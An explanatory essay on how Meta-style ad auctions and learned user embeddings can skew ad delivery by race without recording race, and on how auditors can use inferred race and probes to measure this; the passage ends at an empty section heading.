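# How ad-delivery systems can act on race without recording it, and how to audit them with inferred race

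## How ads are delivered, what a user embedding is, and the claim about race

Online advertising platforms such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram sell businesses the chance to show ads to their users. The advertiser chooses who may see an ad, for instance every adult within thirty miles of a city, which is called ad targeting. The platform then chooses which of those people do see it, which is called ad delivery. Delivery can leave out most of the targeted audience. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) simulates ads that reach 6.5% of the targeted audience, a rate chosen to roughly match earlier audits that ran real ads. At that rate, an ad aimed at 10,000 people reaches about 650 of them.

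US law restricts unequal treatment by race, sex and some other traits, known as protected attributes, in areas such as housing and employment. Meta has restricted how advertisers can target ads. An employer, for example, cannot select the gender of the people it targets. But neutral targeting does not guarantee a neutral audience. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann credit a 2019 study by Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues with proving this. The study found that the delivery of job and housing ads differed by gender and race even when the advertiser had targeted all groups equally.

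This is fairly easy to explain for gender, since Meta's users report their gender to the company. Race is harder to explain because many platforms do not ask for it when a person opens an account, and Meta has to estimate it to measure its own delivery. If a system with no race field still sends ads to racially different audiences, it must get the information some other way. To find out how, we can look at the auction behind each delivery.

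### The auction

Whenever a person scrolls to a spot where an ad can go, Meta's system gathers ads whose targeting includes that person and runs an auction among them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula by which the ads compete:

total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

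The advertiser bid is the amount the advertiser offers to pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely this user is to produce that result. The ad quality score rates the ad's image and text. The platform shows the user the ad with the highest total value. Each showing of an ad to a person is called an impression.

Suppose two ads compete for two people who both match each ad's targeting criteria. An employer bids $4 a click for a job ad, and a landlord bids $5 a click for an apartment ad. Each ad has a quality score of 0.02. The platform predicts a 3% chance that the first person will click the job ad and a 2% chance that the second person will. For the apartment ad, it predicts a 2% chance for each person.

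| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Job ad | 4 × 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.14 | 4 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.10 |
| Apartment ad | 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 | 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12 |

The first person sees the job ad and the second sees the apartment ad, though neither advertiser asked for this. The job ad wins whenever its estimated action rate is above 2.5%, even if only slightly. If there were a thousand people like each of them, a difference of one expected click per hundred impressions would mean that everyone in the first group saw the job ad and no one in the second did. The split is less extreme in real auctions, because many ads compete and the competing ads keep changing, but small differences in prediction can still produce large differences in who sees which ad.

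The example simplifies the auction by holding the bids fixed. Advertisers on Meta generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them, separately for each user. According to Imana and colleagues, Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula and the advertiser sees none of them. Meta's *Bidding overview*, a page for software developers, describes this less precisely, as the company combining the bid strategy, the bid amount and the probability of the desired result into an "effective bid". Predictions about a person could therefore affect the auction through the bid as well as the action rate.

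Race appears nowhere in this arithmetic. Whether it has an influence depends on what goes into the predictions.

### From clicks to a user embedding

A user embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a person's recorded behaviour. A model uses these numbers to predict whether that person will click a given ad. The numbers come from training a model to predict responses such as clicks, so engineers do not choose what each one represents, and often its meaning cannot be put into words.

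Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe one such embedding in some detail in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They call the network that produces it a user summarisation model. The model's training data is a log of ad impressions. Each row describes a user, an ad and past interactions between them, and its label records whether the user clicked.

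The network has two branches, called towers. One tower takes in only facts about the user and turns them into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The other does the same with only facts about the ad. A third part of the network combines the two vectors into a prediction.

As a simplified example, suppose the user and ad vectors each have only two entries, and the top block multiplies matching entries and adds the products (Meta's version is a neural network and does something more elaborate). A user at (0.9, 0.1) and an ad at (2, −1) then score 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7. A user at (0.2, 0.8) scores 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 with the same ad. A higher score means a higher predicted chance of a click. If the first user ignores ads of this kind in the logged data, the prediction was too high, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the score.

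How bad a prediction was is a matter of definition, and the standard one is cross-entropy, the penalty that Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLaTTE*, report for Meta's newer ad models. For one row, with y equal to 1 if the user clicked and 0 otherwise, and with p as the predicted probability, the penalty is

−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the model predicted a 2% chance of a click and the user clicked, the penalty is about 3.9. If it had predicted 10%, the penalty would be 2.3. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty over a very large number of rows.

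This objective trains the user tower to compress into a short vector whatever helps predict clicks across many different ads. People who respond to the same ads therefore tend to get similar vectors, whether they are alike because of a hobby, an income, a neighbourhood or an upbringing.

After training, Meta runs the user tower on its own and stores the vector it produces for each user, so that no heavy computation is needed while someone is scrolling. Timmaraju and colleagues report that Meta repeats this every day to include new users and keep up with changes in existing users' behaviour.

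The engineers also left out any input that directly contains a protected attribute or derives from one. Their stated aim was that the embeddings should "not directly contain" such information. Excluding these inputs doesn't prevent a person or another model from inferring protected attributes from the vector the tower produces.

Meta built the 2023 embedding as an input to the controller of its Variance Reduction System (VRS), which adjusts bids so that the people who see an ad more closely resemble the people eligible to see it. Timmaraju and colleagues do not present the embedding as the source of the estimated action rate. Information about that source has to come from what Meta has published about its ad-ranking models.

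### How Meta's current ad models represent people

Those models used to depend heavily on thousands of signals that engineers designed by hand. Meta's *Sequence learning* (2024) described a switch to models that learn directly from the sequence of things a person has done. The papers of 2025 and 2026 build on that change.

*LLaTTE*, by Xiong and colleagues, is the most detailed of them and describes models that output the probability of a click and the probability of a conversion, meaning a purchase or some other step the advertiser wants. Meta uses these probabilities both to rank ads and to set prices in the auction, so they serve as the estimated action rate in the formula above. The models' main input is a person's history of actions. Each entry includes the time, the type of action, the item and the part of the app where it happened, and sometimes a numerical summary of the item's content.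 The experiments used histories of up to 5,000 actions.

Reading that much history takes too long to do while a page loads, so Meta splits the work between two models. A large "upstream" model reads the history and compresses it into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. It runs in the background, mostly just after a person makes a conversion, and stores the vector. When an ad slot comes up, a smaller ranking model fetches the vector, combines it with the person's more recent actions and the details of the candidate ad, and produces the probabilities. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (August 2026) describes the same two stages and adds that the upstream model strictly separates facts about users from facts about ads.

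That separation bears on race because the upstream model compresses a person's history before anybody knows which ad the person might see. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the model keeps only those signals from far back in the history that are relevant to candidate ads in general. The stored vector is therefore closer to a general description of the person than to a record of interest in, say, running shoes. They also found that, for the same increase in computing, longer histories improved predictions more than deeper or wider networks did, which gives Meta a commercial reason to feed its models more behaviour. The upstream model and its lighter counterpart in the ranker together raised conversions on Facebook's feed and short videos by 4.3%.

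Each user now has many embeddings. *Memento* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes new embeddings of each user every day from about 40 sources, which differ in the type of traffic and in what the model was learning to predict. Each embedding is between 64 and 256 numbers long, and Meta keeps them for a year. When an ad request arrives, the system retrieves the old embeddings most relevant to it and passes them to the models that predict clicks and conversions. Keeping a year of embeddings is meant to capture patterns that a few weeks of data would miss, such as seasonal shopping and changes in stage of life.

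Outside advertising, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, report many user-embedding models that serve recommendations across Meta's products. In their examples of behaviour, one person likes sports and has shared a post about food, another averages 12 likes a day and is on a phone 80% of the time, and a third watched mixed martial arts, then wrestling, then jiu-jitsu. As in 2023, only the user tower is used to serve recommendations, and the rest of each network is used only for training.

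Ad models also use inputs other than behaviour. Meta (2025) introduced GEM, a very large model that learns from people's engagement with ads and ordinary posts and transfers what it learns to hundreds of smaller models that serve users. Its inputs include activity history, age and location. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (August 2026) called it the central model behind the company's ads system and again listed user location among the inputs. Xiong and colleagues put "demographics" first in their list of user features, ahead of the behavioural sequence.

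GEM uses age, which Timmaraju and colleagues give as an example of a protected attribute. We therefore can't assume that the 2023 rule against inputs that contain or derive from protected attributes holds for Meta's ad ranking as a whole. Race is not among the inputs named in these papers, but location is, and location is substantially correlated with race in the United States.

### The claim about race

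In an audit, "race" can refer to two pieces of data. True race means only the race that a person reports, for example on a voter registration form. Inferred race is a label or probability that someone assigns from other data. A common method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and place of residence. Only a few US states publish voter files that record race, so auditors working elsewhere usually have to infer it, and some of the labels will be wrong.

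To calculate how wrong race labels affect an audit of ad delivery, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann had to specify how a biased delivery system treats a mislabelled person. Their model starts from a base rate at which an ad reaches the people targeted, say 10%. Bias lowers the rate for one group and raises it for the other by the same amount, for instance to 8.7% for Black users and 11.3% for White users. The ad then reaches a White man whom BISG has labelled Black at a rate of 11.3% if delivery follows true race, or 8.7% if it follows the label. In the model, delivery follows true race for everyone.

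They briefly defend this choice by arguing that Meta uses BISG to measure skew but relies on user embeddings to decide delivery. For the embeddings, they cite Timmaraju and colleagues' description of the user summarisation model. They say embeddings reflect rich behavioural signals that correlate with race, so delivery is "likely closer to conditioning on true race than on BISG-inferred race". Conditioning on race here means delivering ads at different rates to people of different races, which a system can do without containing a variable called race.

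Imana, Korolova and Heidemann call this a "simplifying assumption" that Meta's practice "partially" supports. They list it among the paper's limitations and leave to future work the possibility that delivery and labelling errors are connected. No experiment in the paper tests the assumption. They checked their method on simulated ads in which they had programmed skew to operate on true race, so the simulation cannot show how Meta's system behaves.

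The citation is weaker support than it looks for the claim that delivery relies on embeddings. The embedding that Timmaraju and colleagues describe feeds the VRS controller, so it is evidence that Meta's *correction* of delivery uses behaviour, but not direct evidence of what ordinary ranking uses. The engineering papers of 2025 and 2026 fill most of this gap, since they describe ranking models that depend on behavioural vectors throughout. The claim now seems well established.

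Surname and address also correlate with race, which is why BISG works. For delivery to lie closer to true race than to the BISG label, the embeddings would have to carry information about race beyond what surname and address give, and the predictions would have to use it. This is plausible with thousands of recorded actions per person, but a correlation of unstated strength between embeddings and race does not establish it. Training also keeps information about race only to the extent that it helps predict responses to ads.

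The comparison leaves out the possibility that delivery follows behaviour itself rather than true race or the label. Behaviour overlaps imperfectly with both. A Black woman whose Instagram history resembles that of most White users might then see roughly the same ads as they do. Delivery would still differ by race on average, but rates would vary among users of the same race, whereas the model uses one rate for every Black user and another for every White user.

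How an auditor should interpret a result depends on whether delivery follows true race or, much like BISG, surname and address. Suppose an audit with inferred labels finds a small difference between racial groups, too small to be statistically significant. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann prove that, in their model, if delivery follows true race, wrong labels shrink any skew that exists. The true difference is then larger than the measured one, and the auditor has reason to correct the figure upwards or pay for a larger test. If delivery instead followed surname and address, the labels would already capture the system's behaviour, and the same correction would overstate the skew by true race.

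An outside auditor also can't settle the question by looking at who saw the ad, because Meta reports only totals, such as how many people an ad reached in a given area, and doesn't identify individuals. The White man with the wrong label is counted in those totals, but an auditor can't use them to work out the rate at which ads reach people like him.

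## Why a model with no race field can still treat people by race

Machine-learning researchers call leaving race out of a model's inputs "fairness through unawareness", and many of them consider it naive. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development nevertheless proposed a rule that would have protected housing algorithms from one kind of discrimination claim if they used neither protected attributes nor close proxies for them (Xiang, 2022). A proxy is a recorded feature, or a combination of features, that carries information about an unrecorded attribute. Xiang objects that removing close proxies does little to ensure an unbiased algorithm. One reason is that a large record of behaviour can reveal race even if no single item in it is a close proxy.

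### Weak signals add up

Suppose a platform records 100 yes-or-no facts about each user, such as whether they follow a particular page. Groups A and B are the same size, and each fact is true of 60% of group A and 40% of group B. A single fact is poor evidence of a user's group, because guessing A when it is true and B when it is false would be wrong 40% of the time.

Counting the signals works much better. A member of A has 60 of them on average and a member of B has 40, so a sensible rule is to guess A for anyone with more than 50, guess B for anyone with fewer, and toss a coin at exactly 50. Assume for now that the signals are independent within each group, meaning that among members of A, having one signal makes a person neither more nor less likely to have another. The number of signals K that a member of A has then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of a wrong guess is

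P(K < 50) + ½ P(K = 50) = 1.7% + 0.5% ≈ 2%

The chance is the same for a member of B. With only 20 signals, it is about 19%.

The evidence about one person also grows quickly with more signals. Each signal a person has multiplies the odds that they belong to A by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each signal they lack divides the odds by 1.5. Someone with 55 of the 100 signals has ten more than they lack, so the odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1.

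Real signals overlap, so combining them helps less. People who follow one basketball team often follow another, so the second team adds little information. If every pair of signals had a correlation ρ within each group, n signals would be equivalent to roughly n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the 100 signals are equivalent to about nine, and the count misclassifies more than a quarter of people. More signals of the same sort would hardly help, since no number of them is equivalent to more than ten. A long history therefore reveals the most when it covers many different parts of a person's life.

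In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that visiting pinterest.com had a small correlation with being female in the United States at the time of writing. The correlation was far too small to identify anyone's gender by itself, but a browsing history contains many such signals. They acknowledge that a small set of features, chosen by hand to be roughly independent of each other, may not reveal an attribute like gender at all.

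This is usually called redundant encoding, a term from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues' *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). Their main example was a tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show each visitor. They warned that membership of a demographic group could be "embedded holographically" in months or years of online activity, meaning that it is spread across the whole record and can't be removed by deleting any one item. They argued that removing a man's sex and the sex he is interested in from his Facebook profile would almost certainly not hide that he is gay, because an informal study had predicted this from the stated preferences of his male friends. They added that the user, the ad network and the advertiser might all be unaware of such an encoding.

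### From embeddings to click predictions

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), an article on data mining and employment law, argued that a model with enough variables will use information about membership of a protected group to the extent that it helps predict the outcome. Training will find how relevant membership is to that outcome, whether or not membership is an input.

A short derivation shows how this works for clicks. Write e for a person's embedding and g for a racial group. By the ordinary rules of probability,

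P(click | e) = Σ P(click | g, e) × P(g | e)

where the sum runs over the groups. Now assume that within each group the embedding gives no further information about who will click, so that P(click | g, e) equals P(click | g). Statisticians call this conditional independence of clicks and embedding given the group. The formula becomes

P(click | e) = Σ P(click | g) × P(g | e)

The best prediction for each person is then an average of the groups' click rates, weighted by how likely the person is to belong to each group.

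Suppose 2% of group A and 1% of group B click an ad, and the embedding contains only the independent signals from the earlier example. The table gives the best click prediction for a person with 60% of the signals, the average in group A, and for a person with 40%, the average in group B.

| Signals in the embedding | Prediction for a person with 60% of them | Prediction for a person with 40% of them |
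|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| 5 | 1.60% | 1.40% |
| 20 | 1.84% | 1.16% |
| 100 | 2.00% | 1.00% |

As the embedding becomes more informative, each person's prediction approaches the rate for their group. If the ad wins the auction whenever the prediction is above 1.7%, with 20 signals it reaches everyone who has at least 12, about 60% of group A and 6% of group B. With 100 signals, it reaches about 96% of group A and 1% of group B.

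Training produces this result without any engineer asking for it. The cross-entropy penalty used in training is lowest, on average, when the prediction for each embedding equals the actual click rate among people with that embedding. In the example, the average penalty per impression is 0.0779 when the model predicts 1.5% for everyone and 0.0770 when it predicts each group's own rate. The reduction is only about 1%, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty wherever the inputs allow it.

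Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification* that the best possible score is automatically calibrated for any group that the inputs identify. Among members of the group given a 2% chance of clicking, for example, 2% do click. They trained a standard model to predict income from US census data and found it close to calibrated for White, Black and Asian people without special effort. Ordinary training thus tends to get each group's average right, so when the groups' averages differ, their average predictions differ too.

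Höltgen and Oliver argue in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity* (2025) that leaving out group membership can still reduce discrimination. The table shows one way this could happen. A model given race would predict 2% and 1% for average members of the two groups, while the model with 20 signals predicts 1.84% and 1.16%. Leaving out race narrows the difference as long as the other inputs encode race imperfectly, but the benefit disappears as the behavioural record grows.

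### What happened when Facebook removed the fields

A legal settlement provided a rare test on a real system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences, an ad targeting tool, took an advertiser's list of people and found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. In 2019 the company settled a housing discrimination lawsuit and built a second version, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, employment and credit ads. Under the settlement terms, which Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) reproduce, the new version could not use a user's age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or answer to the profile question "interested in". It could still use country, region, profession and field of study.

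In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2022), the later version of their study, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues gave both tools the same lists and compared the results. Gender is the simplest case because it was one of the removed fields and Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad aimed at the Lookalike audience, compared with 91.2% when gender was removed.

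For race, they started from a list of 10,000 Black voters in North Carolina, where voters report their race when they register. They then used Facebook's estimates of audience size to work out how many people on two much larger lists, one of Black voters and one of White voters, were in each tool's audience. The Lookalike audience contained 61.0% of the active users on the Black list and 16.0% of those on the White list. The Special Ad audience contained 62.3% and 12.3%, so the racial difference was slightly larger after the fields were removed.

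These percentages describe voters in one state, and the race of most people in each audience was unknown. The experiment also favoured proxies for race more than click prediction does, because the researchers picked the starting list by race, which made behaviour related to race the most useful thing for the tool to match on. A click model would use such behaviour only if it helped predict clicks on the ad in question. Still, the results show that a real system could find people of the same race through the behaviour and profile fields that remained.

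### What "as if conditioning on true race" means

For an audit, Imana and colleagues need something more specific than a racial difference in delivery. Their assumption amounts to this equation:

P(sees ad | true race, inferred race) = P(sees ad | true race)

Among Black users, those whom BISG labels Black and those it labels White must see the ad at the same rate, and the same must hold among White users. The equation concerns average rates, so it can hold even if the platform has not worked out any individual's race. It would also hold if there were no skew, as when an ad reaches people by lottery.

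Arguments for the assumption often conflate three claims. The weakest is that the embedding contains race, meaning that a classifier could predict race from it better than chance. Researchers with access to embeddings can test this.

A stronger claim is that the model uses this information to predict clicks. In the earlier example, where users and ads have two numbers each, an ad at (0, 3) gives no weight to the user's first number. If only that number revealed race, the user's embedding would still reveal race, but the model would not use it to predict clicks on this ad. It would use it for an ad at (2, −1), which does give weight to the first number. A model can therefore use race for some ads and not for others.

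The equation's third assumption is that, among people of the same true race, delivery does not vary with anything else correlated with the inferred label. Location can violate this assumption because both BISG and Meta's ad models use it. If two Black women share a surname, but one lives in a mostly Black neighbourhood and the other in a mostly White one, BISG is more likely to label the second woman White. If the ad model also predicts different click rates for people in the two neighbourhoods, delivery varies with the label among Black women and the equation is false. It would be false even if the embedding revealed race perfectly and the model made full use of it.

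The behavioural signals that Imana and colleagues cite are no evidence that neighbourhood and surname stop mattering once race is known.

### The case for individual interests

The derivation for clicks assumed that, within a racial group, the embedding gives no further information about who will click. This can't be true of real ads, because people of the same race like different things. If it were true, a platform that knew everyone's race could discard the rest of their histories and predict clicks just as well. A model with data on thousands of each person's actions may respond directly to that person's interests. Delivery would then differ by race only because some interests are more common in one group than in another.

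Suppose the click rates are still 2% for group A and 1% for group B, but an interest in some kind of music explains the difference. 75% of A and 25% of B have this interest. In both groups, people with the interest click the ad 2.5% of the time and people without it 0.5% of the time. The table compares a model that responds only to race with one that responds only to the interest.

| | Prediction from race | Prediction from interest |
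|---|---|---|
| Member of A with the interest | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Member of A without it | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Member of B with the interest | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| Member of B without it | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Average for A | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Average for B | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The interest is also a better predictor than race. The average penalty is 0.0742 when predicting from the interest, 0.0770 when predicting from race, and 0.0779 when making the same prediction for everyone. If a person's history reveals the interest, using it reduces the penalty more than four times as much as using race would, and adding race to a model that already has the interest doesn't reduce the penalty further.

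The legal theory of proxies draws much the same distinction. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, say that a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a protected group counts as proxy discrimination only if its usefulness comes partly from that disproportion. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to charge more to members of a Facebook group campaigning for African Americans' access to tests for cancer-linked BRCA variants. Membership predicts claims because members are more likely to carry the variants, so it is a proxy for genetic information. The higher price also falls disproportionately on Black applicants, but that probably has nothing to do with why membership predicts claims.

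Their test is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the neutral feature still predicts the outcome. Membership of the Facebook group would probably stop predicting claims if the insurer controlled for genetic risk, but would predict them as well as before if it controlled for race. The interest in the music example passes the test because it predicts clicks equally well within each race, while the signals in the earlier example fail because they predict nothing within each race.

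Prince and Schwarcz argue that proxy discrimination by AI is "virtually inevitable" when a protected attribute has predictive power that no other available data can capture more directly. They contrast this with a job that suits tall people. A model given neither height nor sex might use Netflix viewing as a proxy for sex, because sex roughly predicts height. Once the model has people's heights, the proxy is no longer useful. In such cases, they expect proxy discrimination to decline as the data improve. Barocas and Selbst had similarly suggested, in a passage Prince and Schwarcz quote, that some discrimination may persist because decision-makers lack information, not because they have a taste for it.

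Advertising seems to suit this argument well, because race itself seldom causes a click and few companies have more direct evidence of people's interests than Meta. As people's recorded histories grow, a model should have less need of race as a rough guide to their interests.

There are still reasons to expect some use of race. A person who has just joined has almost no history, and a new ad has almost no record of who clicks it, so the model has to rely on broad similarities between people. When Meta compresses a person's history, it may also lose an uncommon interest but keep a broad pattern that helps with many ads. Some responses may have no better predictor than race. For instance, if people click more often on ads that picture someone of their own race, their other behaviour may not show which of them do so. Prince and Schwarcz expect real models to mix these cases, and ad delivery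 probably does too.

The interests a system infers from clicks also depend partly on which ads it showed earlier, because people can click only on ads they have seen. If a system rarely showed Black users ads for a certain profession, it would have little evidence of their interest in it.

### Telling race and interests apart

In the table, the averages for A and B are the same whether the model responds to race or to the interest. An auditor will therefore often be unable to tell from delivery totals by race which one the model is responding to, however large the experiment. Finding that an embedding contains race does not distinguish the two either, because an embedding that records an interest more common in one group also contains some information about race. Nor does checking calibration by group, since both models in the table get the group averages right.

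Comparing individuals can help show whether the model is responding to race or to the interest. If it responds only to race, two members of A will receive the same prediction even if only one has the interest. A member of A and a member of B who both have the interest will receive the same prediction if the model responds only to that interest. Someone inside the platform could also add a direct measure of the interest to the model. If the racial difference in predictions then shrank among people who share the interest, that would suggest race had been standing in for it.

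These comparisons require each person's race, and errors in inferred race can make them misleading. In the earlier example, the independent signals predict clicks only because they correlate with group membership. If 20% of each group has the wrong label, people labelled A click 1.86% of the time when they have a given signal and 1.73% when they don't, because those with the signal are more likely to be real members of A. The signal then appears to predict clicks even after the analyst controls for inferred race. An analyst who applied Prince and Schwarcz's test with BISG labels could therefore mistake a pure proxy for a genuine interest.

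Some cases would remain unclear even with perfect data, because some interests are so closely tied to one group that responding to the interest differs little in practice from responding to race. In his lecture slides *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, Barocas (2019) sees no obvious way to decide how strongly a feature must correlate with a protected attribute before the correlation is worrying, or when a feature is relevant enough to justify using it anyway.

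The assumption that Imana and colleagues make could hold even if delivery responds only to interests. In the music example, an ad that wins whenever the prediction is above 1.7% reaches everyone with the interest, which is 75% of A. If the interest is equally common among members of A with the right label and those with the wrong one, the ad reaches 75% of both, and the equation holds. But suppose a fifth of A is mislabelled, and 80% of those with the right label have the interest but only 55% of those with the wrong one do. The ad still reaches 75% of A, so the totals by true race do not change. But delivery now varies with the label among people of the same race, so the equation is false.

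A pattern like this is quite possible with BISG, which is more likely to mislabel people who live where few others share their race. Those people may also share more of their neighbours' interests.

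## Checking from inside how much race an embedding contains

An analyst with access to a platform's embeddings can test whether they contain race. In practice, only the platform's staff, regulators, and researchers working with the company's permission have that access. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that the analyst trains to predict an attribute from an embedding.

### Running a probe

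The analyst first needs the true race of a sample of users. A platform can match its users to voter files in the states that record race, run a survey, or invite people to volunteer the information. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) used race data that members volunteered. People who volunteer may differ from those who don't, so the result may not hold for everyone. BISG labels can't replace this data, because a probe trained on them learns to recover whatever in the embedding correlates with surname and neighbourhood, and it can score well even if the embedding contains nothing else about race.

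The analyst then trains the probe on some of these people and tests it on the rest. The test needs new people because Meta's upstream model stores 2,048 numbers per user, enough for a linear probe to fit any labels for 2,000 people perfectly, even random ones. *FedAU2* (2025) trains on 20% of users and tests on the other 80%, to imitate an attacker who knows few people's attributes. *RAID* (2025), which proposes a defence against such attacks, trains on 80%. The larger training share is better for an auditor who wants to know how much information about race the embedding contains, because a probe trained on too few examples can miss some of it.

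A common score for a probe is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the probe ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The analyst should also measure the AUC of BISG alone, and of a classifier given both the BISG probabilities and the embedding, on the same held-out people. If adding the embedding hardly raises the AUC, the embedding adds little information about race beyond surname and address, and the argument that delivery lies closer to true race than to the BISG label is much weaker. The people whom BISG mislabels are especially informative. If Black users labelled White get about the same probe scores as other Black users, the embedding follows true race. If their scores are closer to those of White users, it follows the label or something correlated with it, such as neighbourhood.

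Comparing a trained probe with off-the-shelf BISG can overstate how much the embedding reveals about race, because some of the probe's advantage may come from the training. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) used the records of about 5.2 million US patients who had reported their race to compare a standard version of BISG that also uses first names with a classifier trained on the same names and locations. The average AUC over five racial groups was 0.861 for BISG and 0.912 for the classifier, although both used the same information about each patient. A classifier trained on the BISG inputs is therefore a fairer baseline for the probe.

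Cheng and colleagues then added more than 1,000 facts about each patient, including insurance, allergies and diagnoses. With the patients now divided into six groups, the average AUC rose only from 0.893 to 0.907. This counts against the idea that a large enough medical record always reveals race. The added facts overlapped too much, or had too little to do with race, to add up like the independent signals in the earlier example.

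Their results also show why auditors should report a probe's errors separately for each group. The classifier correctly identified 72% of Asian patients from names and locations, but only 7% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients. Because the latter were 0.2% of the sample, an overall error rate would have hidden how often the classifier missed them.

### What researchers have recovered from behaviour

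The best-known result on race comes from Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel's *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (2013). They collected the Facebook likes of 58,466 US volunteers and compressed each person's likes into 100 numbers with singular-value decomposition, a method that finds the main patterns in a large table. These numbers are a simple user embedding, though not one trained to predict clicks. A logistic regression on them distinguished African American from White users with an AUC of 0.95.

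The abstract describes this as correct classification in 95% of cases, but each "case" is a pair of users, one from each group, and the classifier only has to put them in the right order. Labelling individuals is harder. Of every 1,000 Black and White users in the sample, about 161 were Black. If the scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, a cut-off that correctly labels 129 of those 161 people as Black would also label 58 White people as Black, so 31% of the people labelled Black would be White.

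In that study, the researchers assigned race labels by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 users, so the result is about how those users looked to the researchers, which again is not the same as their true race.

*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) had self-reported race for 4,248 US Amazon customers, along with a record of whether each customer had bought anything in each of 1,619 product categories. Predictions of race from these records had an AUC on held-out customers of 0.806 for Black, 0.791 for White and 0.764 for Asian customers, compared with about 0.9 for gender. The predictions relied on many weak signals rather than any single category. For example, customers who bought pickles were somewhat more likely to be White and less likely to be Black. The AUC for race was still rising when the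 last categories were added, so a company with more data could probably predict race more accurately.

The test set included only about 71 Black customers, so the AUC for that group is uncertain by roughly 0.06 either way, and the differences between the racial groups could easily be chance. Still, all three scores are well above 0.5. Purchase data of this kind also reaches advertising platforms. Berke and colleagues cite a Consumer Reports study in which Amazon was among the top ten companies sending Facebook data about the participants.

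Neither study used an embedding trained to predict what people will respond to, and such training could discard information about race or concentrate it. Research on embeddings trained this way has mostly looked at gender and age. In *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*, Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) trained a recommender on a million film ratings by 6,040 people, without any demographic data. A probe using each person's 50-number vector predicted gender correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 71.7% for always guessing male. It predicted which of seven age bands a person belonged to correctly 44.9% of the time, compared with 34.7% for always guessing the largest band. The researchers did not test whether it could predict race.

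Resheff and colleagues also prove that if a prediction removes more uncertainty about a person's response than would remain after learning the attribute, the prediction and the embedding behind it must contain some information about the attribute. They conclude that "any meaningful recommendation system" leaks, but ad-click predictions fall far short of the theorem's condition. In the earlier example, learning a person's group lowered the average penalty from 0.0779 to 0.0770. To meet the condition, a model would have to bring the penalty below 0.0009, which means predicting almost every click. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether an ad embedding leaks race, so that has to be measured.

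Later measurements show that leakage varies. *RAID*, which also did not test for race, reports probes of three kinds of recommender on several datasets. It scores them by balanced accuracy, the average across groups of the share the probe classifies correctly. On music listening data from 130,046 people, probes recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of 71% to 73%, where guessing gives 50%. On a different music dataset, balanced accuracy for gender was 62% to 68%, but the probes did no better than guessing at which of three age bands a person belonged to.

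Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, took a different approach, which doesn't need a labelled attribute. The researchers, who work at Amazon, treat a user's embedding as a weighted sum of a few directions, each standing for a pattern such as buying dog food or caring for a baby:

u ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …

They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a large set of directions and rewrites each embedding using only a few of them. A language model then named each direction by comparing the histories of people who scored high on it with those of people who didn't. On embeddings compressed from Amazon purchase records, they used the named directions to look for people who had recently had a child or moved house. Among the top-ranked users, the share who had reported the event in a survey was on average 5.3 times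 the share among all users tested.

Berke and colleagues had used the same purchase dataset to predict race, so the labels for a race test existed, but the tests covered only hobbies, pets, babies and house moves. Kozaczuk and colleagues suggest that an analyst could use the named directions to find and delete sensitive information. This would work best for an attribute with its own direction. Race may well be spread thinly over many directions with names like "gardener" or "gospel listener", and a list with no direction named after race would then be falsely reassuring.

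No published study seems to have probed a platform's own ad-delivery embeddings for race, and the results of Meta's VRS provide only indirect evidence about Meta's embeddings. Other studies have predicted race from likes and purchases, and gender and age from trained embeddings. Together, these findings make it likely that ad embeddings contain information about race, but they don't show how much, or whether it is more than surname and address provide.

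### Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

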